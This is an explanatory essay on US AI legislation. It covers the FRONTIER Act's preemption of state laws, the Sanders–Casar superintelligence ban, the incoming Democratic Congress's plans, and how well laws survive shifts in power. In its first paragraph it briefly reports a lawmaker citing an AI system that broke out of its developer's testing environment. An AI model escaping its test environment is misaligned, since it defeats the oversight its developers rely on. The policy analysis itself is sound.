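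The safety groups can claim that refusing worked, since the sponsors narrowed preemption within seven weeks. It's hard to know how much the ads contributed. The sponsors had published a draft to get comments, and Bullock asked for narrower preemption without attacking anyone. The week the sponsors introduced the new bill, Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans among them, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment. That incident may have made everyone more willing to compromise.

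The improved bill did not pass either. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and every unfinished bill expires when the new Congress meets on January 3. So far, waiting has preserved the state laws but produced no federal ones. It will have been worth it if the next version of the bill is stronger and becomes law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

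Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar asked for far more in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would cover systems that already exist.

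The bill is broad because its supporters want to stop companies before they build a superintelligence. It therefore has to prohibit something that comes earlier, and the earlier it applies, the more ordinary products it's likely to cover. A narrower list of traits would cause less disruption but might miss a dangerous system.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president, but its sponsors can still use it to show voters and other politicians where they stand, and to find out who will join them. Abdul El-Sayed, who proposed a ban in his campaign, will be in the Senate from January. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

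An extreme demand could help more modest bills by making them look reasonable, and a company that fears a ban may settle for audits. But the evidence is mixed. In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people became more supportive of a movement's moderate wing when its radical wing used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone didn't have that effect.

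Opponents can also use such a bill to embarrass its supporters' allies. In March 2019 the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, called a Senate vote on the Green New Deal, hoping to divide the Democrats. All the Republicans and four members of the Democratic caucus voted against it, and the other 43 members of the caucus voted "present." Democrats still passed a large climate law three years later, so the vote evidently didn't ruin their chances, though it's hard to tell whether the Green New Deal helped.

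A Republican leader could do the same with a superintelligence ban, and a Democrat from a competitive state might then avoid every AI bill for fear of seeming to support it. Casar has since made a smaller ban his priority for the next Congress, one on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This ban would be closer to what worries many safety researchers, and it wouldn't obviously take away anything consumers use now. But it would be harder to enforce, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code and someone would have to decide when that became self-improvement.

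### What the new Congress plans to do

Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report from the week of the election, gives their main plans:

| Politician | Expected role | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer | Senate majority leader | Protect consumers from data centers' energy costs |
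| Lori Trahan | House member | Require independent experts to test leading models, and clarify when companies are liable |
| Zoe Lofgren | Seeking to lead the House Science Committee | Develop "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation |
| Greg Casar | Leads House progressives | Make AI executives testify under oath |

The most powerful person in the table wants to deal with electricity bills. Trahan's plan would do more about AI risk, but Hakeem Jeffries will decide what reaches the floor as Speaker. He said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI. Since the election, House leaders have put other subjects first, including healthcare and the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). No leader seems to have announced a date for a vote on testing advanced AI.

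Hearings don't need the president's approval, so they're likely to come first. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report unintended behavior by their AI tools. As a committee chair, she could subpoena companies that refused. Incidents that companies now keep private could reach the news, and public concern might shift a little from data centers toward losing control of AI.

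Passing a law is much harder, because Trump can veto it. By early December Democrats had won 259 House seats with three races undecided, as Beeton (2026), in *Elections Have Consequences*, reported. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290:

290 − 259 = 31 Republicans, or 28 if Democrats win all three remaining races

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. The Senate would also need two-thirds, after first getting past the filibuster, which usually requires 60 votes.

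Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested this and thought a law was much more likely than people expected, particularly after a crisis. Republicans tried to attach preemption to such a bill in 2025 and failed. Even if Trump had to sign the bill, he could still demand preemption in exchange.

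The veto therefore favors the kind of bargain that safety groups rejected. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this, arguing that Democrats' appetite for regulation and the president's resistance to it could produce a light law that deals with the main concerns. Campaigners who think light rules are inadequate can wait until 2029 and hope for a friendlier president, but companies would then spend two more years building advanced models without a federal law.

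Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors expected Congress to slow AI development. Companies can cite that fall to argue against regulation in public as well as in private lobbying, since many voters have retirement savings in those shares.

### If power changes hands

Any law passed before January 2029 would need Trump's signature or a large number of Republican votes. Either would make it harder for later Republicans to call the law a Democratic scheme, which should help it last. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, for example, became secure only after conservatives adopted it.

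A Democratic law passed in 2029 would be more vulnerable to repeal. If it passed the Senate with 60 votes, opponents would normally need 60 to repeal it. But if Democrats abolished the filibuster to pass a licensing system, Republicans could later repeal it by a simple majority, much as they undid large parts of the 2022 climate law.

Some laws survive with support from only one party. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and when Republicans tried to repeal parts of it in 2017, the Senate rejected the bill 51 to 49. By then, millions of people had gained health insurance and knew what they would lose. A law that prevents an AI disaster has no comparable group of grateful voters, because people can't tell whether they would have been victims.

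Opponents can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with few Republican votes. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told the staff to stop almost all their work. Congress later cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half but has not repealed the law that created it.

This danger makes the terms of preemption especially important. If a future administration declined to license auditors under something like the FRONTIER Act, the federal audits would stop and states still couldn't replace them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which generally supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal rules that replace them are ready. Congress could go further and let state laws take effect again whenever federal enforcement lapses.

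It also matters whether companies can still release models when the agency overseeing them stops working. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could release a model unless the government stepped in, so a careless developer would benefit if the agency had no staff. Drug companies, by contrast, can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and in 1992 they agreed to pay fees so that it could hire more reviewers. If AI companies needed a license before releasing their most capable models, they'd have the same reason to keep the regulator funded, though they'd also have a strong reason to press it to approve their models.
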